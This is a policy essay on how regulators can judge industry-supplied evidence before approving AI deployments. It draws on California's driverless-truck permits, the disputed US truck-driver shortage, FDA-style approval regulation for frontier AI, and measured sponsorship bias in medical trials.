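# How regulators should weigh industry-supplied evidence when deciding on AI deployment

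## What must a company show before it may deploy an AI system?

In many industries, a company must satisfy a public agency before it may sell or operate a new product, as makers of medicines and aircraft have done for decades. Governments now apply versions of this requirement to artificial intelligence, from the software that steers a truck to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The applicant, a company or trade group seeking a permit, an exemption or a favourable rule, usually supplies most of the evidence and gains if the agency says yes. Regulators therefore have to work out what each piece of evidence proves and how far to trust it.

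Driverless trucks are a convenient example because California has only just written rules for them. The state banned even the testing of autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds until its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the ban on 28 April 2026. In August, the DMV gave the first test permits to Aurora Innovation and Kodiak AI, two companies that build self-driving trucks. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, describes the permits as narrow, requiring a safety driver behind the wheel and keeping the trucks off most roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less.

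### Need, benefit and safety

Supporters of driverless trucks often make several claims at once. William Hall, who owns a trucking business at the Port of Oakland, told a local television station that the industry's biggest problem is drivers: "It's finding drivers, it's keeping drivers and it's keeping them safe." He said driverless trucks make all of that easier (Rodríguez, 2026, *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*). His remark combines a claim about the labour market with a claim about crashes, and the two need quite different evidence.

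A need claim is that some problem, such as a shortage of drivers, makes deployment necessary. The evidence for it is data on pay, vacancies and how long drivers stay in the job, not data from the truck. A benefit claim is that deployment would improve something, such as by making freight cheaper or faster. To support it, an applicant has to compare freight with and without the trucks, and say who gains and who loses. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) quotes Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, calling the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation". That is a benefit claim, but nobody can test it unless Burnette attaches a quantity to it. A safety claim is that the truck will not expose people to more risk than the law allows. The applicant must support it with crash and failure records, a fair comparison with human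 drivers on similar roads, and an argument that the tests covered the conditions the truck will meet.

A real driver shortage would not show that the truck is safe, or even that it would help, because the shortage may be in work the truck cannot do. A truck that runs between highway depots does little for a port that lacks local drivers. Similarly, even if the truck drives very well, California may already have enough drivers, and the haulage company may keep all the savings. An agency may still need to consider these claims together, since a pressing need or a large benefit might justify some extra risk. But it can weigh a benefit against a risk only once it has some idea of the size of each.

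California's application process is mostly about safety. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the deployment rule, a heavy-truck company must log 500,000 autonomous miles with a driver aboard and another 500,000 without one. It must also file records of collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, and describe its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An applicant could meet these requirements without showing that the state lacks drivers or that freight would get cheaper.

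Teamsters California, part of a union that represents truck drivers, took the economic question to court instead, suing the DMV on 5 August 2026. In their press release, the Teamsters (2026) accuse the department of using a shortcut meant for rules with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year, and of claiming that no jobs would be lost. R Street Institute, a think tank that regards the suit as obstruction, says the disputed step is a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment.

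The union's own figure needs the same checking. According to Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, the union suggests in its lawsuit that the rules could "eventually" wipe out the jobs of more than 200,000 employee drivers. An eventual loss is weak evidence about the first year, the period that counts for the shortcut, especially since companies must drive a million test miles before they may deploy. But the threshold covers benefits as well as costs, so anyone who expects the rules to transform freight can defend the shortcut only by saying that the gains will come later, in which case the job losses may come later too.

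### Why agencies depend on applicants

A company that applies to deploy a self-driving truck has the truck, its sensor logs, the engineers, and a list of the faults they fixed and the ones they did not. To repeat the company's tests, a regulator would need a fleet and a million miles of driving, which the DMV's $3,275 application fee would not cover. The same holds for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, observe that the main cost of this kind of regulation lies in the experiments that companies run before the agency's decision.

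Regulators can rely on companies for evidence and still be well informed. Carpenter and Ezell point to banking, where US government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners and see hundreds of indicators on each bank every quarter. Developers of advanced AI face no comparable oversight. Many hesitate to share information about their models, and some never write up their internal tests.

Kodiak said in September 2026 that the safety case for its driverless long-haul truck was 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Kodiak both prepares the safety case and assesses how complete it is. The figure measures how much of the work is done, not the probability that the truck is safe, and the remaining 7% could include the hardest problems. Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* quotes a Teamsters statement complaining that companies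 "still won't fully disclose safety data". The union has its own reasons for saying so, but without the data outsiders can neither confirm the complaint nor dismiss it.

### Who has to prove what, and how well

The burden of proof is the duty to produce convincing evidence. It matters most when the evidence is unclear, because whoever carries the burden then loses. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. In most American civil lawsuits the claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The burden and the standard can be set separately. For example, a legislature could put the burden on companies but set the standard so low that any well-presented report would meet it.

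In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, says developers should be "responsible for proving" that their systems work as claimed, but does not specify how strong the proof has to be.

Under California's truck rules, the burden of proof shifts once a company has its permit, even though the safety standard stays the same. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the DMV may grant a deployment permit only if the company's testing satisfies it that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules leave undefined. It may later revoke the permit if it finds that the vehicle does pose such a risk. If a truck has a good record on dry highways but an ambiguous one in rain, the ambiguity therefore counts against the company before the permit is granted, but in its favour afterwards unless the DMV can find another ground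 for acting. The company must also certify in its application that it is satisfied the trucks are safe. This makes someone answerable but adds little evidence, since a company with serious doubts is unlikely to apply.

Whatever the standard, an American agency must be able to defend its finding. Federal courts ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave a reasoned explanation connecting the record to its decision. The Supreme Court applied this test in 1983 when it rejected the repeal of a federal rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. An agency may rely on an interested party's evidence, but it must explain why it found that evidence persuasive and answer the serious objections in the record. State agencies work under state law. The California DMV issued its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the truck rules after three rounds of public comment.

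### What an agency can do with weak evidence

New drugs face the strictest of the common legal arrangements. A company tests a compound on animals and then on people, first for basic toxicity and then for safety and effect in patients. It submits the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which weighs safety and efficacy together. Congress introduced review before sale in the 1930s but did not require evidence of effectiveness until 1962. If the evidence is weak, the FDA can keep the drug off the market without having to show that it is harmful.

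That power shrinks after approval, as the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger regulation of the industry, stresses in its study of the FDA as a model for AI. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count which found that, after five years, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they owed on drugs approved in 2008. An agency that accepts thin evidence in exchange for a promise of better evidence gives up much of its power to make the company keep that promise.

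Vehicle permits depend on stated conditions, which give an agency options between full approval and refusal. California's DMV can ask for more information, consult outside experts or keep a company at the stage that requires a driver in the vehicle. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department may also restrict fleet size, operating locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it. If a company makes a weak case for driving in fog, the department can therefore issue a permit that excludes fog. To expand its operations later, the company must update its safety case and, for heavy trucks, drive another 250,000 test miles.

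Other authorities ask for less. For years, the federal vehicle safety agency has invited manufacturers to publish voluntary self-assessments. Covington notes that the agency neither approves nor comments on them. Texas, Arizona and Michigan already allow freight deliveries with no safety driver aboard, according to Trucking Dive.

Most laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) let a company deploy a model but require it to publish or report information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the statutes in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An official who receives a weak safety report under such a law may be able to ask questions, or seek a penalty if the company broke a reporting duty. But a weak report does not by itself keep the model off the market, so the burden of proof in effect falls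 on whoever wants to stop the deployment.

Governments without a formal power to veto AI deployments sometimes intervene ad hoc. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that in mid-2026 the US government forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model and paused the launch of an OpenAI model. Such intervention can be fast, but there is no settled standard of proof, so a company cannot know beforehand what it would have to show.

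### How a veto produces evidence

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which the regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. California's truck permit also fits this definition, though it leaves more room for partial answers. A barrier to entry alone is not enough. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the work with Ezell, Carpenter (2024) notes that many governments demand a fee or a form before a product goes on sale, and that the FDA inspects food without generally deciding which foods may be sold.

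Making permission depend on testing changes what companies do. In a hypothetical case, a company would launch once it was 80% confident in its product, because the expected profit then outweighs the expected loss. If an agency requires 95% confidence, the company has a reason to keep testing after it reaches 80%, as long as the prospective profit exceeds the cost of the extra trials. The agency can also dictate how companies run the tests, because it will not approve a product on the basis of tests that don't follow its methods. Drug companies also have a reason to keep the FDA's trust, because they return to it with new products, which earn them the most, and losing its trust over one drug puts the next one at risk.

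Much of the evidence on new drugs therefore exists because the regulator can veto them, and an agency that only invites companies to send what they have should expect less evidence. However, the companies' incentive is to persuade the regulator, which is different from looking for faults. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that companies sometimes see parts of late-stage trial records that the regulator does not.

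### Does the drug model suit AI?

American officials disagreed for much of 2026 about what a company must show before it may deploy an AI system. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering a process to release new models once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The executive order that followed in June rejected the idea, although Just Security argues that the order's government benchmark for dangerous cyber capabilities is just what a mandatory system would need. In July the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI." By then, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, industry and the administration were gradually moving towards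 a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton revived the drug comparison in October (Shibu, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

Carpenter doubts that the FDA analogy transfers easily to AI, despite having more reason than most to like it. A drug is a fixed molecule, so evidence from thousands of patients is all about the same product. Developers and their customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after release, and it is hard to say when the result becomes a new product that needs a new decision. Drug reviewers also know roughly which harms to look for, and can use decades of data to estimate the probability of liver damage, for example. Nobody has such estimates for the gravest AI risks, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. Testers who attack a model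 to find its weaknesses tend to try what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

A decision at the point of sale may also come too late, because a thief can copy and run an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug stays on the shelf. A regulator would also have to detect developers who never apply for approval, including those abroad. Data-centre operators might notice large training runs because they need so much computing power, which helps as long as frontier models stay expensive to build.

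The AI Now Institute also argues that a general-purpose model has no single use against which reviewers can judge its benefit, whereas they can ask whether a drug works against a particular disease. The institute thinks FDA-style review fits specific applications better. On that view, a driverless truck with approved routes and stated weather limits is more like a drug than like the model behind a chatbot.

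Some critics worry more about who would benefit from licensing. NTIA records the fear that it would protect established companies, and the comments it received reflected the commenters' interests. OpenAI supported licences for the most capable future models, while Engine, which represents start-ups, warned of a "regulatory moat". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, predicts that an AI approver would punish companies that are out of political favour. Both licensing and improvised intervention carry that risk, but an approval agency would at least have to publish a standard and defend its reasons in court.

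The measurement problem is the most serious of these objections. If nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, neither the agency nor the developer can honestly certify that the risk is small. That is a reason not to trust such a certification, but whether a model should stay on the market while the uncertainty lasts depends on where a legislature has put the burden of proof.

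Carpenter and Ezell do not think the obstacles are permanent. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they expect regulators to learn what to measure by starting with lighter AI rules. They also see a danger in waiting to learn from experience, because the worst harms may be hard to recover from.

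## How can an agency test a claim that workers are in short supply?

An agency can check a claim that workers are in short supply without much help from the applicant, because governments already collect data on pay, employment and movement between jobs. The long American debate over truck drivers shows how much an agency can learn from these data. Trucking companies have complained of a driver shortage for most of the time since Congress deregulated the industry in 1980, and developers of driverless trucks now cite that complaint to argue that the country needs their product.

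Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks*, a handout that promotes the technology, cites a forecast that the United States may be short of 160,000 drivers by 2030. The forecast comes from the American Trucking Associations (ATA), the industry's main trade group, which published four of the handout's nine references. According to *The driver shortage* (2025), an opinion piece in Land Line, the ATA itself cites a shortage whenever lawmakers ask why it supports driverless trucks, heavier trucks or 18-year-old interstate drivers. Land Line is the magazine of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which denies that a shortage exists, so this is an opponent's description. But the ATA does defend the claim that drivers are in short supply. In July 2025 its president, Chris Spear, complained to a Senate hearing of "self-serving factless claims" that there was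 no shortage.

### What counts as a shortage

To an economist, a shortage exists when employers want to hire more workers at the going wage than are willing to work for it. Suppose trucking companies want 110,000 drivers at $25 an hour, but only 100,000 people will do the job for that, leaving the companies 10,000 drivers short. If they raise pay to $28, more people will apply and some companies will decide they can manage with fewer drivers. The gap may then close at around 105,000 drivers, without any change to the law or the trucks.

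A shortage therefore lasts only if something keeps blocking that adjustment. Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues (2023) go through the possible obstacles in *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?*. The government could cap wages, but no such cap applies to American truck drivers. Training could take years, as it may for nurses and engineers, but most courses for the licence that long-distance drivers need last six or seven weeks, and a Minnesota community college charged $6,000 for one in 2022. Demand could also rise so steadily that new workers never catch up, but freight prices don't fit that pattern. They rose and fell in cycles between 2007 and 2018, as demand jumped and carriers then added capacity. These conditions make it hard to explain a trucking shortage that lasts several decades, though one of several months is easy to explain.

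Some of the disagreement is about what "shortage" means. Lockridge (2019), in *Labor Department Analysis Questions Driver Shortage*, quotes the freight analyst Avery Vise as saying that the industry "could eliminate a driver shortage by paying more", although it would usually have to give up profit. A carrier that cannot find drivers at a wage it considers affordable may sincerely call that a shortage. An agency should ask what wage the carrier has in mind, because driverless trucks might be filling a gap or might only be saving carriers from raising pay.

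### Two decades of forecasts

The ATA began estimating the size of the shortage in 2005, with a report it commissioned from the consultancy Global Insight. The consultants estimated the future supply of drivers by combining the share of each demographic group that drove trucks with population forecasts. They took future demand from a model of the economy. The difference was a projected shortfall of 111,000 drivers in 2014, "in the absence of substantial market adjustments".

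Bob Costello, the ATA's chief economist, described a similar method in 2019 in Transport Topics' *Is There a Truck Driver Shortage or Not?* He said that, on the demand side, the association looks at how many trucks and drivers the industry needs to "optimally move that freight". This method gave an estimated shortage of almost 51,000 drivers for 2017. But carriers would not necessarily hire the optimal number of drivers at the going wage, so the estimate may not measure a shortage in the economist's sense. Burks and colleagues don't object to such projections in principle, but they find the ATA's methods not fully transparent. They note that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes similar projections every two years without declaring that occupations have a long-term shortage.

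Land Line's *ATA's "Driver Shortage" Refuted By … ATA* compares some of the association's forecasts with figures it published later. The table adds the association's more recent forecasts, which are for future dates.

| Year of forecast | Year it refers to | Predicted shortage | ATA's later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2016 | 73,500 | 36,500 |
| 2015 | 2018 | about 120,000 | about 60,000 |
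| 2015 | 2023 | about 160,000 | about 60,000 |
| 2019 | 2028 | 160,000 | none yet |
| 2021 | 2030 | 160,000 | none yet |
| 2023 | 2031 | 160,000 | none yet |

The later figures are about half the forecast or less. However, they are the ATA's own estimates rather than counts of empty trucks, and the 60,000 for 2023 is another forecast, made in October 2022. The comparison therefore shows that the 2015 forecasts were high by the association's own estimates, but not how many drivers were actually missing. In both 2015 and 2023, the ATA forecast that the shortage would reach 160,000 drivers in eight years.

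Costello calls the forecast "a warning, a trend forecast, if things do not change". Demand for freight rose in 2014 and carriers complained, but truckload pay also went up and the industry drew more drivers from groups that had seldom supplied them. By 2016 the market was sluggish. Global Insight's forecast assumed no such adjustment, so the outcome doesn't refute it. But a regulator needs to know how many drivers will be missing after pay has had time to adjust, and the ATA's method cannot estimate that.

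### What the labour data show

*Is the U.S. labor market for truck drivers broken?*, a 2019 article by Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco in the *Monthly Labor Review*, tested the claim using national data on heavy-truck drivers. It compared their unemployment with that in other occupations and examined whether people moved into and out of driving as wages changed. Burks is an economist who drove trucks and handled freight from 1976 to 1988. Monaco worked for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the journal but did not adopt the article's conclusions.

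Since about 2000, unemployment had been persistently lower among truck drivers than among workers in some jobs that need similar skills, so the market was fairly tight. But people still entered and left the occupation in response to pay, as they normally do. Burks and Monaco concluded that the market "appears to work as well as any other blue-collar labor market". Burks and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Phares and Balthrop, which found that entry into truck driving responded more to wages than entry into other manual jobs did.

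Costello replied in the American Trucking Associations' *ATA Statement on Flaws in Bureau of Labor Statistics’ Driver Shortage Article* (2019). He pointed out that the ATA had always placed the shortage mainly in long-haul truckload work, in which carriers take full trailers from one customer to another. Burks and Monaco had acknowledged that their data could not separate these drivers from the rest. Costello also said that carriers lacked qualified drivers, not applicants. Carriers must turn away people who are too young, fail a drug test or lack the right licence, and many also insist on a clean driving record. He said that they reject 90% of applicants in some cases.

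The 90% figure is weak evidence of a shortage, although it is fair to exclude unqualified applicants from the supply. A carrier with ten applicants for every job would reject 90% of them even if it filled every truck. The figure can also overcount bad drivers, because one who applies to ten carriers adds ten rejections, while a good driver who takes the first offer adds one acceptance. Costello also argued that rising wages suggested "a systemic issue". But pay rises in a temporary shortage too, and that is how the shortage ends. To show a lasting shortage, the ATA would need evidence that drivers' pay kept rising faster than pay in similar jobs and still failed to attract enough people.

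In 2023 Burks and Monaco returned to the question with two other economists, this time looking at long-haul truckload work. No public data series covers exactly these drivers, so they used the nearest available. Hourly earnings in residential construction, a common alternative for truckers, had been higher than in long-distance trucking since about 2000, except for a short period in 2011 and 2012 when the gap almost closed. This counts against a long shortage, because carriers short of drivers should have raised pay, although it could also mean that they would not or could not pay more.

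The employment figures are more persuasive. Between the low point after the 2008 financial crisis and February 2016, real hourly pay for non-managerial staff in long-distance general freight rose by 11%, and their number rose by 15.7%. Part of this growth was recovery from a deep recession, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that higher pay does not attract workers.

Vacancies would be the most direct evidence, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports them for a broad group that also includes shops, warehouses and utilities. Before relying on a claimed shortage, an agency could ask carriers how many trucks stand idle for lack of a driver, what wage they are offering and how long each job has been open. Burks and colleagues found short-term shortages that the market resolved, but no convincing evidence of a long-term one. The data are too coarse to rule out a small, lasting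 shortage in one part of the industry. But the ATA is making the claim, and it has not shown that such a shortage exists.

### How a carrier can hire all year without a shortage

Both sides agree that long-haul truckload carriers lose drivers very fast. In the ATA's own surveys from 1996 to 2023, annual turnover averaged 92.7% at the larger truckload carriers, 15% in fleets that companies such as retailers run for themselves, and 11.8% among the long-distance drivers of less-than-truckload carriers, which combine small shipments and run mostly between their own terminals. Truckload carriers pay by the mile, and their drivers often work irregular hours without knowing when they will get home. Even in early 2010, when other manual jobs were very scarce, turnover at the larger truckload carriers was 39%.

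Turnover can look like a shortage. Suppose ten carriers have 1,000 trucks each, and exactly 10,000 qualified drivers want to work at the current wage. Each carrier loses and replaces 900 drivers a year (90% turnover), and each driver who leaves takes three weeks to start with another carrier. On an average day, each carrier has about 52 empty trucks (900 × 3 ÷ 52), so the ten carriers together report about 520 unfilled jobs. But about 520 drivers are between jobs on the same day, so there are enough drivers for all the trucks. If turnover fell to 15%, each carrier would have only about nine empty trucks, even if no new drivers entered the trade.

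Turnover could cause a shortage if the drivers who left gave up driving, because carriers would have to keep finding new people. So an agency should ask where departing drivers go, not just how many leave.

The American Trucking Associations told Congress in 2023 that the trucking industry would have to hire 1.2 million drivers over the next decade. Every large occupation has to replace people who retire or leave, so a large hiring total is weak evidence that replacements will be hard to find.

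According to Burks and colleagues, turnover stays high because carriers save money by tolerating it. A carrier could keep its drivers longer by paying them more or by rerouting trucks to get them home regularly, but both cost money, and in a very competitive business the cheapest combination includes a lot of recruiting. Their model also suggests that partly automated trucks, which the industry presents as a remedy, could make turnover worse. That result does not apply to trucks with nobody in the cab, but it is a reason not to assume that every kind of automation will solve a carrier's staffing problem.

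### The groups that deny the shortage

OOIDA has its own interests, because its members include drivers who own their trucks and compete with large carriers for freight, and more drivers generally mean more trucks and lower rates. OOIDA also opposes lowering the age limit for interstate drivers, which the ATA justifies by citing a shortage.

Some of OOIDA's claims go beyond its evidence. One of its executives said there had "never been a driver shortage", although Burks and colleagues, whose work OOIDA cites, found several brief shortages. OOIDA also says the ATA has never shown how it gets its numbers, but consultants' reports from 1997 and 2005 describe the method in some detail.

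Land Line lists the US Department of Labor, the Institute of Labor Economics and the National Academies as having rejected the claim of a shortage. The Department of Labor said that Burks and Monaco's article did not represent its position. The Institute of Labor Economics takes no positions on policy and published the 2023 work as a discussion paper. Burks and Monaco worked on both the article and the discussion paper, so an agency should not count the two as independent confirmations.

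The National Academies' 2024 study of driver pay would add more, because it comes from a separate body. According to Land Line, the study dismissed the shortage claim as contrary to the basic principles of supply and demand. But Land Line is a party to the dispute and its summary is one sentence long, so an agency should check the study itself for the data behind the finding.

The Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, told the Senate hearing in July 2025 that unionised carriers have turnover of only 10 or 15%. This is close to the ATA's figure for less-than-truckload carriers. But drivers at those carriers also have more predictable routes, so an agency cannot tell from the comparison how much of the lower turnover is due to union contracts.

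### The market in 2026

Most of this evidence stops in 2023, and the market has changed since. In July 2025, Land Line still described a freight recession that had begun in 2022, with more trucks than the available freight needed. Carriers may have trouble keeping drivers in such a market, but the industry as a whole has too much capacity.

Government policy then began to reduce the supply of drivers. FleetOwner's *Sikh Coalition sues California DMV to challenge revocation of immigrant truck driver* (2025) reports that California's revocation of commercial licences affected more than 20,000 immigrant drivers, and that changes to the rules on non-citizens' licences and English proficiency could remove hundreds of thousands of drivers nationwide. By October 2026 Lockridge was reporting higher recruiting costs, a shrinking pool of drivers and renewed competition over pay. The carrier Roehl was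 offering experienced drivers $10,000, paid in instalments, to join.

So the case for a shortage is stronger in late 2026 than it was a year earlier, though these are early signs. Bonuses for experienced drivers mostly move them between carriers, whereas a general pay rise can also bring in new drivers. An agency should check whether drivers' pay is now rising faster than construction pay and whether more people are qualifying for licences. If both are happening, the shortage should ease within months unless the rules keep removing drivers. A company that has only just begun testing in California may not have driverless trucks in service by then.

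The right remedy also depends on the cause of the shortage. FleetOwner mentions clerical errors in connection with the California licences. If the state cancelled a qualified driver's licence over a paperwork mistake, it can get that driver back by correcting the mistake, which is quicker than approving a new kind of truck.

### California's rules did not depend on a shortage

California's DMV began drafting its new rules in 2021, according to FreightWaves' *Teamsters suit tests California's driverless truck rules*. The rules allow heavy driverless vehicles to carry freight, but generally not passengers. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that at least 200,000 of the million test miles must be in California, and that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas. A company must apply to modify its permit if it wants to change the level of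 automation, or even the days its trucks run.

The California DMV also requires driverless vehicle companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and to order their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a company a notice when its driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law.

The California DMV did not try to establish that the state lacks drivers. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) lists eight documents the department relied on. Several deal with hard braking or risky driving, and three are guides from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body. None is a study of the labour market. The department says it has "no evidence" of an adverse impact on business and that the rules may create jobs. That is weak reassurance about drivers' jobs, because the department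 lists no study that could have found job losses.

Teamsters California centred its lawsuit on the missing economic study. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the DMV estimated the rules would cost people and businesses $5.8 million. The union estimates first-year costs at almost $288 million in direct effects, or almost $576 million with indirect effects included. The union's direct estimate alone is nearly six times the $50 million threshold for a full assessment.

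The union's argument is weaker on what it counts as a cost. Much of its total is money that driverless-truck companies would choose to spend in California on buildings, vehicles, test drivers and technicians. The DMV could argue that the rules allow this spending but don't require it. The union can reply that the assessment is meant to measure economic impact, which includes hundreds of millions of dollars of new investment, whether or not it is welcome.

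R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) concedes that the procedural complaint may have merit, but objects that the union wants the rules repealed rather than asking for the missing study. According to Riquelmy, the union does want a judge to set the rules aside, but it also wants them declared a major regulation, which would make the study compulsory. The DMV is still processing permit applications.

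### Where the union's job figures come from

Press reports of the lawsuit give job losses of either 200,000 or 400,000. Both numbers come from a passage in the union's petition, which Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) quotes. The union says that driverless trucks could in time eliminate the jobs of over 200,000 semi-truck drivers who work as employees, and that a "similarly large number" of self-employed drivers "could also be impacted". The self-employed drivers drive vehicles of between 10,001 and 25,999 pounds, much lighter than a loaded semi-truck.

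Engadget added the two groups together, changed "impacted" to "lose their jobs", and reported that the rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work. NEFI refers to 200,000 "union driver jobs", and *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) refers to "hundreds of thousands of union jobs", but the petition's figure is for employees, not union members. Teamsters California has about 250,000 members across many industries, so 200,000 of them are unlikely to drive semi-trucks. The Teamsters' own press release gives no job-loss figure.

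Even the 200,000 figure is better read as the number of drivers who might be exposed than as a forecast of losses, because the quoted passage gives no date and no estimate of how many trucks companies would deploy. Burks and colleagues estimate that long-haul truckload work accounts for only about 16% to 20% of employed heavy-truck drivers nationally. If California is similar, some 30,000 to 40,000 of the 200,000 do the work that driverless trucks seem best suited to take over first. This is not an upper limit, since other long-distance drivers could lose work too, but the industry itself expects people to keep doing local deliveries.

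The union's number has much the same flaw as the ATA's forecasts, since both leave out how people and companies would adjust. The larger the driver shortage is, the fewer drivers the technology would displace, because a driverless truck takes nobody's job if the truck it replaces had no driver.

### Do the same tests work for doctors?

A company with an AI system for diagnosis or prescribing can similarly claim that doctors are in short supply. In 2024 the Association of American Medical Colleges, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, forecast that the United States would be short of 13,500 to 86,000 physicians by 2036. In 2021 it had forecast a shortage of 37,800 to 124,000 by 2034. The association campaigns for more public funding to train doctors, so it has an interest in predicting a shortage. Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. A federal advisory committee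 predicted in 1980 that there would be a surplus of about 70,000 physicians by 1990, but later planners worried about shortages instead.

Comparing old forecasts with outcomes is just as useful in medicine, but pay is a much poorer guide. An American doctor trains for at least seven years after college, and the number of training posts limits how many can enter. Higher pay would therefore add few doctors for years, which makes a long shortage far more plausible than in trucking. Government programmes and insurers also set much of what doctors earn, so flat pay would not disprove a shortage. Waiting times and unfilled posts are better evidence. An agency should look at them by region and specialty, because the country can have enough doctors overall while a rural county has no psychiatrist.

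### What a real shortage would justify

When drivers are scarce, a driverless truck can move freight that would otherwise have waited. Without a shortage, it mostly does work that a carrier could have hired someone to do, and the main benefit is the saving on wages. A shortage therefore makes deployment more valuable, provided the trucks can do the work that lacks drivers. Where the law lets an agency weigh benefits against risks, a shortage could be a reason to review applications faster or allow a larger trial.

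A worker shortage is no reason to think the truck is safer. An agency that accepts less safety evidence because freight is waiting may be making a reasonable trade, but it should say so openly and not count the shortage as evidence of safety.

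## How much does the funder of a study affect its findings?

Public statistics are much less help in judging a new product's safety or usefulness than in judging a labour shortage, so an agency has to rely mainly on studies the applicant ran or paid for. Sponsorship bias is the tendency of such studies to favour whoever paid for them. Researchers have measured it most thoroughly in medicine, where journals ask authors to declare their funding and different teams often test the same product.

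Lundh and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The review pooled 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

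### How large is the effect?

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a type of product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would find the same. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The difference is substantial, but most of the favourable sponsored results in these examples would be expected even at the independent rate.

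In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of the trials with industry funding had a positive main result, compared with 67% of those without it.

The estimate for results is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for it as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They found only four papers on harms, and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies might therefore be about a third less likely to report reassuring safety results, or almost three times as likely, a range too wide to be of much use to a regulator who mainly wants to know whether a product is safe.

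Lundh and colleagues also checked whether sponsored studies were of lower quality. Reviewers normally judge a trial with a checklist, which covers whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the report includes all the outcomes. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of these points, and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of the treatment, so the usual quality checks did not explain why sponsored studies were more favourable. An agency that finds no fault in an applicant's study using such a checklist has not dealt with sponsorship bias, because the checklist covers only that study, and the company may have run others or chosen an easy question.

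More recent trials show a similar pattern. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 600 trials, of which 409 had some company funding. The conclusions favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by companies (92.1%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (about 80%). Favourable conclusions were therefore about 1.15 times as common in the trials funded only by companies. The article reports this difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, which looks much larger than the Cochrane figures. Odds ratios grow quickly when nearly every trial is favourable, so an official who reads 2.9 as "almost three times as likely" will overstate the effect.

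Both groups in that comparison had industry money, so it can't show how independent trials would have turned out. Doctors may also cite favourable trials more often, which would push up both percentages. Siena and colleagues say that their results do not necessarily prove bias.

A much larger ratio comes from research on diet drinks. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, collected 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect people's weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, against one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. That is a ratio of 17, but it is based on only four sponsored reviews. It would have fallen to 11.5 if one fewer sponsored review had been favourable, or to under 9 if one more of the 23 had been. The confidence interval runs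 from about 2 to 127. Mandrioli and colleagues also counted reviews that named no funder as non-industry, and 13 of the 31 named none.

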